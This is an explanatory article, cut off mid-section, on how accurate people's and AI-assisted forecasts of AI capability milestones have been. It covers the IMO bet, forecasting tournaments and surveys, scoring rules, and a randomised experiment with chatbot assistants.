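# Accuracy of AI-assisted forecasts of AI capability milestones

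## What is being forecast, and how AI tools can help

An AI capability milestone is a stated level of AI performance that someone can check by a date, such as a benchmark score, the length of task an AI system can complete, or a solved problem. Researchers, officials and hobbyists forecast when AI systems will reach such milestones, and many of them now consult AI tools. No randomised trial appears to have tested whether these tools make milestone forecasts more accurate, so much of the evidence comes from related cases, such as people forecasting elections with an AI assistant or AI systems forecasting on their own.

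One well-known milestone question concerned the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), an annual contest in which pre-university students attempt six hard problems and about 8% of them win gold. In November 2021 Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two AI safety researchers with different views of how AI would develop, chose this question because they disagreed about the answer and would learn it fairly soon. Christiano wrote up the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. The milestone required an AI built before the contest to be capable of winning gold in at least one of the years 2022 to 2025, under the time limits and other conditions of the IMO Grand Challenge, an existing proposal for such a test. Christiano put the chance below 8% and Yudkowsky put it above 16%, though Christiano later treated Yudkowsky's figure as exactly 16%.

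The conditions mattered in 2024, when Google DeepMind's systems reached silver standard. Experts first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and the computation took two to three days, so even a gold won that way would have broken the time limit. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that a year later the company's new model worked in ordinary language, solved five of the six problems within the 4.5-hour limit and earned 35 of 42 points. IMO coordinators graded its answers by the criteria they used for the students, but did not check the model or the process behind the answers.

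The last step is resolution, which means deciding the outcome under rules fixed in advance. On Manifold, a prediction site that uses play money, the olympiad entry in *Will an AI get gold on this Olympiad* resolved YES. Two readers commenting on Christiano's post disagreed about whether OpenAI's own gold-level result, announced that month, met the standards agreed for the bet. On Metaculus, a forecasting site that pools its users' estimates, *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) stayed open after the July results because it covers only open-source AI.

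A gold medal is also a loose measure of ability. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* treats medals as a fickle metric because the score needed for gold depends only on how the human contestants do. An AI could win gold on a set of problems that suits machines and troubles students, then miss it on the next year's set. Christiano had already raised his probability of a gold because four contests gave an AI four chances at a favorable set.

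### Three forms of question

The bet was about the probability that an event happens by a certain date. Metaculus asked for the same kind of forecast about FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, in *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?* The question received forecasts from 293 people and resolved No.

A forecaster can instead predict a value, such as a benchmark score, for a given date. In AI Digest's survey *AI 2025 Forecasts*, respondents predicted the best score that AI would reach by the end of 2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast was 88% and the actual score was 80.9%. For FrontierMath, the median forecast was 40% and the actual score was 40.7%.

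A forecaster can instead predict the date when a milestone will be reached. In 2022, the Metaculus user qumeric posted *When will an AI win a Gold Medal in the International Olympiad*, a question about the informatics olympiad. The community's estimate was 28 November 2025, and Metaculus resolved the question to 3 February 2025.

A forecaster who gives a full probability distribution can convert between these forms. For example, a distribution over arrival dates also gives the probability of arrival by any deadline, which is the sum of the probabilities for all earlier dates. A single figure provides much less information. A median forecast of 40% on FrontierMath implies even odds of a score above 40%, but almost nothing about the chance of a score above 85%. People's forecasts also vary with how the question is framed. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma,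 Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) notes that framing can shift expert estimates by 10 to 15 years even when the definition of the target stays the same. An AI tool that helps people with one form of forecast may therefore do little for another.

### Scores and track records

For yes-or-no events the usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes:

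$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here *p* is the probability a forecaster gave to an event, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Suppose one forecaster gives 80% and another 60% to an event that happens. The 80% forecast scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, and the 60% forecast scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16. Had the event not happened, the scores would have been 0.64 and 0.36. Someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25 whatever happens. (Forecasts of numbers and dates need other scores.)

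Forecasters get the best (lowest) expected Brier score by stating the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes the probability is *q* but states *p* should expect a score of (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). They control only the first term, which is zero when *p* = *q*.

If the olympiad bet came out in Yudkowsky's favour, he scored about 0.71 on it and Christiano about 0.85, both far worse than a forecast of 50% would have scored. Christiano had calculated beforehand how much the result should change an observer's trust in each of them. Yudkowsky had given a gold twice the probability that Christiano had, so an observer who began by weighting them equally would, on a mechanical rule, give Yudkowsky twice the weight after a gold. Without a gold, Christiano's relative weight would have risen by a factor of 92/84, or about 1.1. A commenter objected that a doubling was far too strong.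 Christiano largely agreed, saying that neither man had thought carefully about the olympiad and that it was reasonable not to update much either way.

The earlier example shows that a single outcome is weak evidence of who forecasts better. If the true chance of the event is 60%, the 60% forecaster is exactly right and the 80% forecaster is overconfident. Yet the overconfident forecaster gets the better score whenever the event happens, which is six times in ten. Over many such questions, the 60% forecaster leads by 0.04 per question on average, but the lead on any one question has a standard deviation of about 0.2. The expected lead is twice its standard error only after about 96 independent questions.

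Calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen, can also be seen only over many questions. Of all the events to which a calibrated forecaster gives 70%, about 70% happen. A forecaster can be well calibrated and nearly useless, for instance by giving every question the same long-run average. The aim in the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) is therefore to make forecasts as sharp as possible while keeping them calibrated. Adjusting the probabilities statistically sometimes helps. In a forecasting contest for bots, such an adjustment improved the bots' Brier score by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions, according to results compiled in *AI forecasting in 2026 what 11 analyses say*.

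Superforecasters are people whom researchers selected for their unusually accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey on the future of AI, includes 60 of them. They earned their records on geopolitical questions, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, and it is unclear whether that skill carries over to AI. A 2022 tournament asked when AI would win an olympiad gold medal. Superforecasters gave the eventual outcome a 2.3% probability and subject experts gave it 8.6%, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The superforecasters did worse, but this is only one question.

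### How AI enters a forecast

The most modest use of an AI tool is to find evidence, such as the current best score, the rules of the question, or the date of the next model release. This can matter a good deal. In the 2025 survey, some respondents seem to have reasoned from a SWE-bench Verified score of 55% although OpenAI's o3 model had already scored 71.7%, probably because the organisers updated the reference numbers only some weeks after launch. An assistant that searches the web might have caught this, though one that relies on its training data might have repeated the old figure with more confidence.

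A tool can also suggest a number, which the person then adopts, adjusts or ignores. The benefit depends as much on how well the person judges the tool as on how good the tool is, because people can ignore good suggestions or be misled by bad ones.

An AI can also criticise a person's written reasoning. RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning tasks, has a theoretical maximum average score of about 1.82, but some respondents forecast higher scores. Epoch AI interpreted their written reasons as showing that they had not considered the maximum at all. Any critic, human or AI, would have been useful there. But criticism can also persuade people to abandon a sound forecast that they defend badly.

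An AI forecaster produces the forecast itself. Xu and colleagues describe a scheme in which a language model starts with the question and the information available at that moment, chooses an action such as a search or a calculation, reads the result, and repeats this until it gives a probability. But they also cite one study of several such systems in which removing the language model left accuracy unchanged or improved it.

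Finally, forecasters can average an AI's forecast with people's forecasts to get a pooled forecast. For example, forecasts of 80% and 60% average to 70%. If the event happens, the pooled forecast has a squared error of 0.09, while the squared errors of the two separate forecasts average 0.10. Whenever two forecasts differ, the squared error of their average is lower than the average of their squared errors. But in this example the 80% forecast is much more accurate than the pooled forecast, with a squared error of 0.04.

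### Three comparisons

People who claim that AI improves forecasting often conflate three comparisons: assisted people against unassisted people, AI against people, and people and AI together against whichever does better alone. Some invented Brier scores show how much the results of these comparisons can differ.

If people alone score 0.20 (lower is better), an AI forecaster alone scores 0.10, and people who consult it score 0.15, then the AI's help makes people more accurate, but the AI alone is more accurate still. If people instead score 0.15, the AI scores 0.20, and the average of their forecasts scores 0.14, then including the AI improves the forecast even though the AI is less accurate than the people. This happens when the two make different mistakes, so that some of their errors cancel.

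An AI that forecasts better than people may still fail to help them if they cannot tell when to trust it or will not change their minds. Nor does an improvement in people's forecasts when they use an assistant show that the assistant forecasts well. It may help merely by keeping them thinking about the question for longer, which an assistant with no forecasting skill could do as well. To rule this out, an experimenter has to assign people to the assistant at random and give the others a comparable task.

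Another problem with comparing the average of the AI and human forecasts to the better of the two is that someone would have to know which is better before the outcomes are known. With only a handful of resolved questions to go on, averaging can be a sensible choice even if the average later turns out slightly less accurate than the AI alone or the people alone.

### Why AI milestones may be different

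Much of the evidence on whether AI tools help forecasters comes from questions about politics, prices and world events. There are several reasons it might not carry over to AI milestones, but these are conjectures that could be tested against resolved questions.

AI capabilities improve quickly. The best FrontierMath score was 2% when the 2025 survey opened, 24% once OpenAI had announced o3, and 40.7% by the end of the year. Sarma and colleagues observe that leading benchmarks often saturate, with models coming close to the maximum score, within two years of release. An AI tool whose training data ended months ago therefore starts from outdated information, which is less of a handicap when forecasting, for example, a parliamentary election. But a fast trend may be easy to extrapolate if it is steady, and the median FrontierMath forecast was within one percentage point of the outcome.

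Election forecasters can study decades of past elections, but forecasters of AI milestones have few precedents. Sarma and colleagues count the lack of resolved forecasts among the main weaknesses of forecasting artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most economically valuable work), and they add that experts necessarily have no track record on that question. AI tools are no better off, because they learn from the same short history.

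Outcomes may also be correlated. Epoch AI notes that scores on the benchmarks in the 2025 survey are quite correlated across models, perhaps because they reflect one underlying level of capability. If so, a single strong model can raise five scores at once, and a forecaster who was too cautious about one was probably too cautious about the rest. Five such questions then provide much less evidence about accuracy than five of the 96 independent ones in the calculation above. Election forecasts share this problem to a degree, because polls often miss in the same direction in neighbouring states.

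Companies hold some of the evidence privately. The OpenAI model that reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Math Olympiad was experimental, and Willison's *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* reports that the company planned no release at that level of mathematical ability for months. A Manifold market on the olympiad jumped to 93% on the announcement, so the people who had run the model knew something that the traders did not. OpenAI also has privileged access to a benchmark. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* discloses that the company owns 300 of the questions and can see the solutions to all but 50. An AI assistant that searches the public web cannot find what a company has not published, and the company chooses which scores to report. Some respondents to the 2025 survey expected laboratories to withhold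 high scores on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, but the best published score reached 82%, above the median forecast of 62%.

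## How accurate people's forecasts of AI milestones have been

Forecasters have underestimated AI benchmark scores more often than they have overestimated them, but the size of their errors varies widely. One survey's median forecast, made about a year ahead, was within a point of the actual score. Another panel expected a score for the end of 2030 that AI systems apparently passed in 2026.

### Two early tournaments

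In 2019 Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, commissioned AI forecasts from Metaculus. The resulting AI Progress tournament offered prize money on 111 questions, with horizons from six months to more than six years. By June 2023, 69 of them had resolved unambiguously. An analysis published by Open Philanthropy (2023) compared the outcome of each of these with Metaculus's pooled forecast when the question closed.

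Each pooled forecast was a probability distribution, so the analyst could calculate how much probability the forecasters had placed below the actual outcome. Over many questions, these percentages spread evenly between 0% and 100% if the forecasts are unbiased. A cluster near 100% means that outcomes are repeatedly higher than the forecasters expected.

Forecasts on the 69 questions showed no overall bias, because forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of machine-learning papers, and these errors cancelled out. Forecasts of economic indicators, such as the market value of technology companies, were slightly high, but the difference could be due to chance. The overestimates may mean little for AI. One of the computing measures was the TOP500, a ranking of supercomputers that mostly run numerical simulations, and some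 of the top machines have no graphics processors, the chips that run most AI.

The forecasts were also not very accurate. Metaculus's log score is higher when a forecast places more probability near the actual value, and a forecast that spreads its probability evenly over the whole range gets zero. The tournament's average was 0.70, against 2.17 for all numerical questions on the site, and about 30% of the forecasts did no better than an even spread. Scores were no better on questions with shorter horizons or more forecasters (the number ranged from 25 to 100). In a smaller Metaculus series from 2019 and 2020, top forecasters and AI safety experts averaged 1.77 on 11 numerical questions and showed no bias, but those questions were different and may have been easier.

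The next tournament, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute had 169 superforecasters and subject experts forecast risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and rewarded them for accuracy and for persuading one another. Participants last changed their forecasts on 31 October, according to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had outcomes, including three about benchmarks on which language models had scored much higher than participants expected. The table gives the probability that each group had assigned to the result, as the Forecasting Research Institute reports it.

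| Benchmark | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (reading comprehension on long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |

If these are the probabilities of a score at least as high as the actual one, a forecast centred on the outcome would have given 50%. On that reading, the experts' forecasts were only a little too low on QuALITY, and the superforecasters' were far too low on MATH and MMLU. With the olympiad question included, the average probability was 24.6% for the experts and 9.7% for the superforecasters.

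The institute also compared participants with two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. Over all 38 questions, individual superforecasters and experts did not beat either rule. Taking the median of their forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was perhaps enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule. Many of these questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, which favour such rules. On the AI benchmarks, the no-change rule would have done worse than the participants, because scores rose by more than participants expected. The trend rule is harder to beat, and a person needs only a spreadsheet to apply it, so an AI assistant that improved people's forecasts only by extending the trend would be useful but a modest achievement.

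### The AI Digest survey for 2025

The most detailed results come from AI Digest's survey for 2025, which opened in late 2024 and drew 421 respondents, mainly through posts on X and a newsletter. The figures below come from Epoch AI. Each median is the middle value of the respondents' median forecasts. Some respondents also gave a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome, and the last column shows how many of those ranges contained it.

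| Question | Level when survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% ranges containing outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55.0% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench (hacking tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
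| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2.0% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |

The median forecast was too low on four of the five benchmarks, though the difference was trivial on RE-Bench and FrontierMath. The largest miss was on Cybench, where respondents expected the score to rise by 27 points and it rose by 47. On SWE-bench Verified, the median was too high by 7.1 points, only slightly better than repeating o3's score of 71.7%, which would have missed by 9.2 points. The median beat a no-change forecast by much more on FrontierMath, where repeating o3's 24% would have missed by almost 17 points.

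The near-perfect FrontierMath median was partly luck. OpenAI announced o3 while people were still answering the survey. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* counts 138 ranked forecasters who answered before the announcement and 275 who answered after it. Epoch AI found that the median of the earlier answers was around 30% too low and the median of the later ones around 10% too high, so both were much less accurate than the combined median. The timing also affected individual rankings. Daniel Kokotajlo, of the AI Futures Project, came 41st overall but eighth among those who answered before the announcement.

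Averaged over the five benchmarks, about 81% of forecasters' 80% ranges contained the outcome. This is only limited evidence of good calibration, because everyone who answered a question was forecasting the same outcome, which makes five correlated tests, not several hundred. Fewer than 40% of respondents to each question gave a valid range, and they may have been more careful than the rest. The ranges for revenue were clearly too narrow or too low.

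The outcomes are also less exact than their decimals suggest. The RE-Bench result comes from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and other models released around that time might have done better. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, and Epoch AI raised the outcome from 66.3% to 72.6% after first publishing its analysis, perhaps without recalculating the share of forecast ranges that contained it. OpenAI measured o3's 24% on FrontierMath, while Epoch AI measured the final 40.7%. When Epoch AI tested o3, it scored only about 18.7%, and that gap of about five points is much larger than a forecast error of less than one point.

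Respondents did worse on questions about AI's effects. Their revenue forecast was only about half the actual figure, partly because they had received an outdated revenue figure. Many also assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year. Tripling from $6.4 billion, a better estimate of revenue at the end of 2024, would have given $19.2 billion, but revenue grew to almost five times the 2024 estimate. Respondents overestimated public concern. Their median forecast was that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

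AI Digest also asked for the probability that OpenAI would raise its risk ratings for its models. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. All three ratings rose. The Brier score of these medians is about 0.26, slightly worse than always answering 50%, though three related questions are too few to conclude much from. The forecast for a fourth category, persuasion, could not be scored because OpenAI dropped the category. Metaculus similarly annulled the part about FrontierMath's hardest tier in *What will be the highest scores in these AI benchmarks*, which drew 143 forecasters and covered scores before September 2026. Track records leave out such questions, which makes them a little misleading if the omitted questions are unusual, for instance because a benchmark changed when models began to do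 well on it.

### Forecasts from the LEAP panel

AI Digest's respondents were volunteers with a strong interest in AI. LEAP draws on a wider group of 339 experts from computer science, industry, economics and policy, along with superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Most of LEAP's questions run to 2027 or later, but a few forecasts of benchmark scores can already be compared with results.

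In the first wave, in summer 2025, panelists forecast the highest score on FrontierMath by 1 January of 2026, 2028 and 2031. The organisers told them the best score so far was 19%. For 2031, the median expert forecast 75% and the median member of the public 50%. A quarter of the experts forecast 60% or less, while 23% expected at least 90%.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) puts the best score at 94% by September 2026. Todd writes about AI and has been a LEAP panelist since August 2025. Since LEAP asked for the highest score reached by each date, a weaker result later cannot lower the outcome. The official figure might still differ from 94%, because the question covers only the original problems of April 2025 and the organisers can adjust the result if a model has trained on the answers. Only a very large adjustment would bring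 the result close to the public's median forecast.

LEAP scores forecasts of this kind one percentile at a time. If *q* is the forecast for a given percentile, *y* is the outcome and *τ* is the percentile written as a fraction, the penalty is

$$L_\tau(q,y)=\begin{cases}\tau\,(y-q) & \text{if } y\ge q\\ (1-\tau)\,(q-y) & \text{if } y<q\end{cases}$$

For a median, *τ* is 0.5, so the penalty is half the distance between the forecast and the outcome. If the outcome is 94%, the penalty is 9.5 for a median forecast of 75% and 22 for one of 50%. For a 25th percentile, the formula penalises overestimates three times as heavily as underestimates, because an honest forecaster expects the outcome to fall below that value only one time in four.

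Todd's own FrontierMath forecast is harder to score than he suggests. He says he forecast 32% for the end of 2026, but LEAP had no question about that date. If the forecast was for 1 January 2026, it was about nine points too low, since the score then was 40.7%. If it was for 1 January 2028, it was at least 62 points too low.

The other benchmark with a result is LiveCodeBench Pro, a growing set of competitive programming problems. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, LEAP panelists forecast the best score on its hard problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the problems from the third quarter of 2025. The institute concluded that the final result would be at least 33%.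 That is more than double the experts' forecast for 2026, and AI reached it about five years earlier than they expected.

Todd gives a different result for the same benchmark, 53% by the end of 2025, but doesn't say which problem set it covers. It may be a score on medium-difficulty problems. *LiveCodeBench Pro*, the paper that introduced the benchmark, reported that the best model scored 53% on those and 0% on hard ones. In that case, Todd's figure can't be used to judge the LEAP forecasts. It could also be a score on a different quarter's hard problems. A reader who commented on the institute's post counted only 15 problems in the hard set, of which GPT-5.2 had solved five. Solving eight of 15 would give 53%. The discrepancy remains unresolved, but the 33% figure is safer because the institute names the model and the quarter. The experts' forecasts were too low by either figure.

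With 15 problems, though, each solution adds almost seven percentage points. The median forecast of 14% meant about two solved problems, when each of the four leading models had solved one. The same commenter pointed out that those four models had solved three different problems between them, so GPT-5.2 added only two that none of them had solved. The experts clearly expected too little, but a jump from 7% to 33% makes the advance look larger than it was.

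### Did almost everyone underestimate AI?

Todd argues that over the 18 months to October 2026 almost everyone expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. In his account, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, experts did better, and company leaders were the main group to overestimate it, though only slightly. Besides the benchmarks, he cites forecasts of revenue, forecasts about unsolved mathematics problems, and LEAP's spring 2026 forecasts of the length of task AI could complete. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annual revenue to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had reached $100 billion by July. On task length, a model had already reached 3 hours 6 minutes in May, when the three groups' median forecasts for the end of the year were between 3 and 3.5 hours, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters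 Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

Todd scores his own forecasts and chose the comparisons himself after most of the outcomes were known. He does report results that count against him. Of the five formal forecasts he tallies, three were within his stated range and two were much too low, and he thinks his revenue forecast of $225 billion for the end of 2026 may be too high. But anyone who looks back for forecasts to test a thesis will remember some more easily than others. The AI Digest survey is better evidence because it fixed its questions in advance, and it only partly supports his claim.

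The survey fully supports Todd on revenue. Its median forecast was close on two benchmarks and too high on one. Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher who finished third in the survey, wrote on her blog Planned Obsolescence that she had overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath, which she had forecast a week before o3. On Metaculus, 22 people forecast 42.4% in *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?*, slightly above the outcome, though their latest estimate may date from well into the year. Todd notes that events have moved at 70% to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress published in 2025. The scenario therefore somewhat overestimated the overall pace of progress, even though it underestimated revenue.

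The accuracy of the AI Digest survey forecasts may also depend on who answered. Half of the respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that this would lead to extremely bad outcomes. A group that expects fast progress will look accurate in a year of fast progress, but its forecasts might have been far too high if progress had slowed. However, respondents who expected such machines by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than the others but did not score better, which is evidence against this explanation. They scored slightly worse, though chance could easily explain the difference.

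Sarma and colleagues list selection bias among the main weaknesses of expert surveys, and LEAP has some of it. Of its experts, 28% had ties to effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in AI risk, compared with 14% of the people invited. Only 8% worked at leading AI companies, compared with 18% of those invited. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to match the invitation list and found no meaningful change. Reweighting cannot correct for differences they did not measure, such as how closely people follow new model releases.

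Todd's explanation of his own errors may apply to other people. Progress had accelerated in 2024, and in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. That was a reasonable response to uncertainty, and it would have looked good had the trend slowed. He also thought about scores in the wrong way. A rise from 2% to 4% is a doubling, so its equivalent from a starting point of 10% is a rise to 20%, whereas he had tended to add the same two points and expect 12%. (The rule has to fail as scores approach 100%, which is one reason why a forecaster might overshoot on a benchmark such as SWE-bench Verified.)

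The evidence supports a narrower claim than the one in Todd's title. Broad panels of experts and superforecasters have underestimated benchmark scores, and most groups have underestimated revenue. But a self-selected group of people who follow AI closely made nearly right forecasts of benchmark scores one year ahead.

### Experts, superforecasters and the public

Experts gave higher probabilities than superforecasters to all four AI results in the 2022 tournament, but the two groups were almost equally accurate over all 38 resolved questions. Experts also expected more progress on the climate questions, where this made them less accurate. They forecast that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, superforecasters forecast $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. For carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, experts forecast 0.60 million tonnes a year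 and superforecasters 0.32, against an actual 0.01. Experts may be more optimistic about technology, which makes their forecasts more accurate when a technology exceeds expectations and less accurate when it falls short.

In LEAP, superforecasters and experts mostly agree, though superforecasters expect slightly less progress. This gap may be shrinking. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, superforecasters raised their estimate of AI's impact by 2040 by 0.39 levels on a ten-level scale, while experts raised theirs by 0.20. Nobody can score that question for many years, but the change suggests that superforecasters took recent results seriously.

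In the 2022 comparison, a sample of educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would place them at about the third percentile. That score covers all 38 questions, so it does not show how well they forecast AI in particular. In LEAP, the public expected less progress than experts in 71% of the 68 forecasts where it was clear which answers meant more progress, and more progress in 21%. Expecting less progress has so far made the public's forecasts on FrontierMath less accurate.

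People's past accuracy is only weakly related to what they expect from AI. Murphy and colleagues compared LEAP forecasts from part of their public sample with the same people's earlier accuracy scores, and found correlations from −0.2 to 0.27. People with poorer records tended to expect faster progress on drug discovery, autonomous vehicles and a few other subjects, but they tended to expect less AI investment.

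Company leaders are the hardest group to score because most of their statements do not define an outcome that someone could check. In December 2024, for example, Elon Musk called it increasingly likely that AI would surpass the intelligence of any single human by the end of 2025, and reasonable people could still disagree about whether it did. Murphy and colleagues say that they could not compare the leaders' claims directly with LEAP's questions. Todd's rule of thumb is that whatever company leaders predict for the next six months will happen in six to 18 months.

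### Why these scores cannot show whether AI helped

None of these exercises appears to have recorded which participants consulted AI tools. This matters little for the 2022 tournament, because participants finished a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and any language model they consulted would have been much weaker than today's. People who answered the AI Digest and LEAP surveys had capable assistants available, and some probably used one.

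LEAP's time records would not show whether a panelist used a chatbot in another tab. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey and the median superforecaster 90, but the survey software stops the clock when someone leaves the page, even to do research. Chatbot use would be recorded only if the panelist mentioned it in the written reasons.

The documented uses of AI are in running and scoring these exercises. LEAP's organisers use both people and language models to judge the quality of panelists' written reasons. In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), Cotra reports that she relied heavily on two AI models, Fable and Sol, to check how ten of her predictions for the year stood in August. Sarma and colleagues describe a method that builds generative AI into an expert panel's process for working towards agreement. None of this shows whether using an AI assistant makes a person's forecasts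 more accurate.

Suppose a share *s* of participants used AI, with an average error of *E*₁, and the rest had an average error of *E*₀. The average error of the whole group is then

$$\bar{E} = sE_1 + (1-s)E_0$$

The organisers know only the left-hand side, the average error. An average error of 12 points could mean that half the participants used AI and missed by 10 points while the others missed by 14. It could equally mean that the AI users missed by 14 and the others by 10, or that AI made no difference.

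Asking people whether they had used AI would let the organisers calculate separate errors for users and non-users, but would not show whether AI caused any difference. Users might follow AI news more closely than non-users, and so forecast better even without the tool. In the AI Digest survey, they might also have been more likely to answer after o3's announcement, which changed the FrontierMath forecasts a great deal. The organisers could adjust for the date of each answer, but not for everything else that might differ between the two groups.

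Comparing forecasts from different years does not show whether AI assistance improves accuracy either. Superforecasters gave low probabilities to the benchmark results in 2022, and AI Digest's respondents came close to several results in 2025, after capable assistants had become common. But the later forecasters were different people who answered different questions, looked only about a year ahead, and had already seen the rapid progress that surprised the earlier group.

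## Experiments that gave forecasters an AI assistant

Assigning AI tools at random avoids the self-selection that limits the surveys. In the main experiment of this kind, people given a strong AI assistant made errors about a quarter smaller than people given a weak one. Earlier experiments, which showed forecasters the output of statistical models, found little or no effect on the average person's accuracy. None of these experiments included questions about AI capability milestones.

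### An experiment with 991 people

For *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), Schoenegger, Park and colleagues recruited 1,152 people on 21 November 2023 through Prolific, an online platform for paid research participants. Everyone forecast six numbers that would be known by the end of the year. After a first message, they could consult a chatbot as much or as little as they liked. They earned $5, and three people drawn at random from the ten most accurate won another $100. The analysis covers the 991 people who passed an attention check and used their chatbot. Excluding the others could unbalance the groups if more people avoided one chatbot than another, though the researchers had announced this rule in advance.

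The researchers gave each person one of three chatbots at random. Two ran on GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI had released two weeks earlier. The researchers instructed one of these to act as a superforecaster by starting from base rates (how often similar things had happened before), adjusting for the present case, weighing the arguments on both sides and giving an estimate with a range. They instructed the other to ignore base rates, take extreme positions, admit no uncertainty and make its bias sound reasonable. The control group's chatbot ran on DaVinci-003, an older and much weaker model, with instructions to be helpful but give no forecasts. GPT-4 Turbo had no internet access and its training data ended in April 2023, so it did not have the latest figures.

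The researchers measured error as the distance between a person's forecast and the actual number. They had planned to limit the most extreme errors only in the control group, but did so for everyone because a few answers were wrong by orders of magnitude and would have dominated the averages. They then divided the errors on each question by the standard deviation of the control group's errors, which puts all six questions on a common scale where lower is better.

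| Question, for December 2023 | Control | Superforecasting assistant | Biased assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing value of the Dow Jones Transportation Average | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Refugees and migrants reaching Europe across the Mediterranean | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| Bitcoin's hash rate (the computing speed of its network) | 1.99 | 2.10 | 1.47 |
| Commercial flights in operation worldwide | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
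| AI papers published on arXiv, a preprint site | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Russian roubles per US dollar | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Average | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |

The superforecasting assistant reduced the average error by 24%, and the biased assistant reduced it by 28%. Both groups were clearly more accurate than the control group, but the difference between the two assistants could easily be due to chance. The journal version, *AI-augmented predictions* (2025), reports the same gains.

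The Bitcoin question strongly influenced these averages. Many people seem to have confused the hash rate with the price of a bitcoin, which is far smaller. The median forecast in the biased assistant's group was five orders of magnitude higher than in the other groups, which brought it closer to the truth. Without that question, the superforecasting assistant reduced errors by 41% and the biased one by 29%, a significant difference. The researchers decided to run this analysis after seeing the data and warn that it needs replication. Both assistants beat the control with or without the Bitcoin question, but which assistant was better depends on whether it is included.

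Only the question about papers concerned AI, and the superforecasting assistant reduced the error on it from 0.68 to 0.30. But the number of AI papers doesn't measure what AI systems can do, and it rarely jumps the way benchmark scores do when a new model appears.

Six questions are also very few. The 95% confidence interval for the superforecasting assistant's effect, a reduction in error of 0.14 to 0.28, reflects how much people varied. It indicates what might happen with new people and the same six questions. To find out what might happen with new questions, one can treat the six differences between the control and assistant columns as a small sample. Their mean is 0.21 and their standard deviation is 0.18, so the interval is roughly

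$$0.21 \pm 2.57 \times \frac{0.18}{\sqrt{6}} = 0.21 \pm 0.19$$

That interval runs from 0.02 to 0.40, so the assistant probably helps on questions of this kind, but the gain could be tiny or very large. The same calculation for the biased assistant gives an interval from slightly below zero to about 0.51.

### Who gained, and on which questions

In several other fields, such as customer support and programming, AI assistance has helped weaker performers most. To test whether this holds for forecasting, the researchers asked everyone for three probabilities: that US petrol would exceed $4 a gallon by the end of the year, that an earthquake of magnitude 5 or more would occur somewhere in the world, and that Mike Johnson would stop being Speaker of the House. Participants also guessed the average answer others would give. The researchers ranked participants on both tasks and split them into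 a more skilled and a less skilled half.

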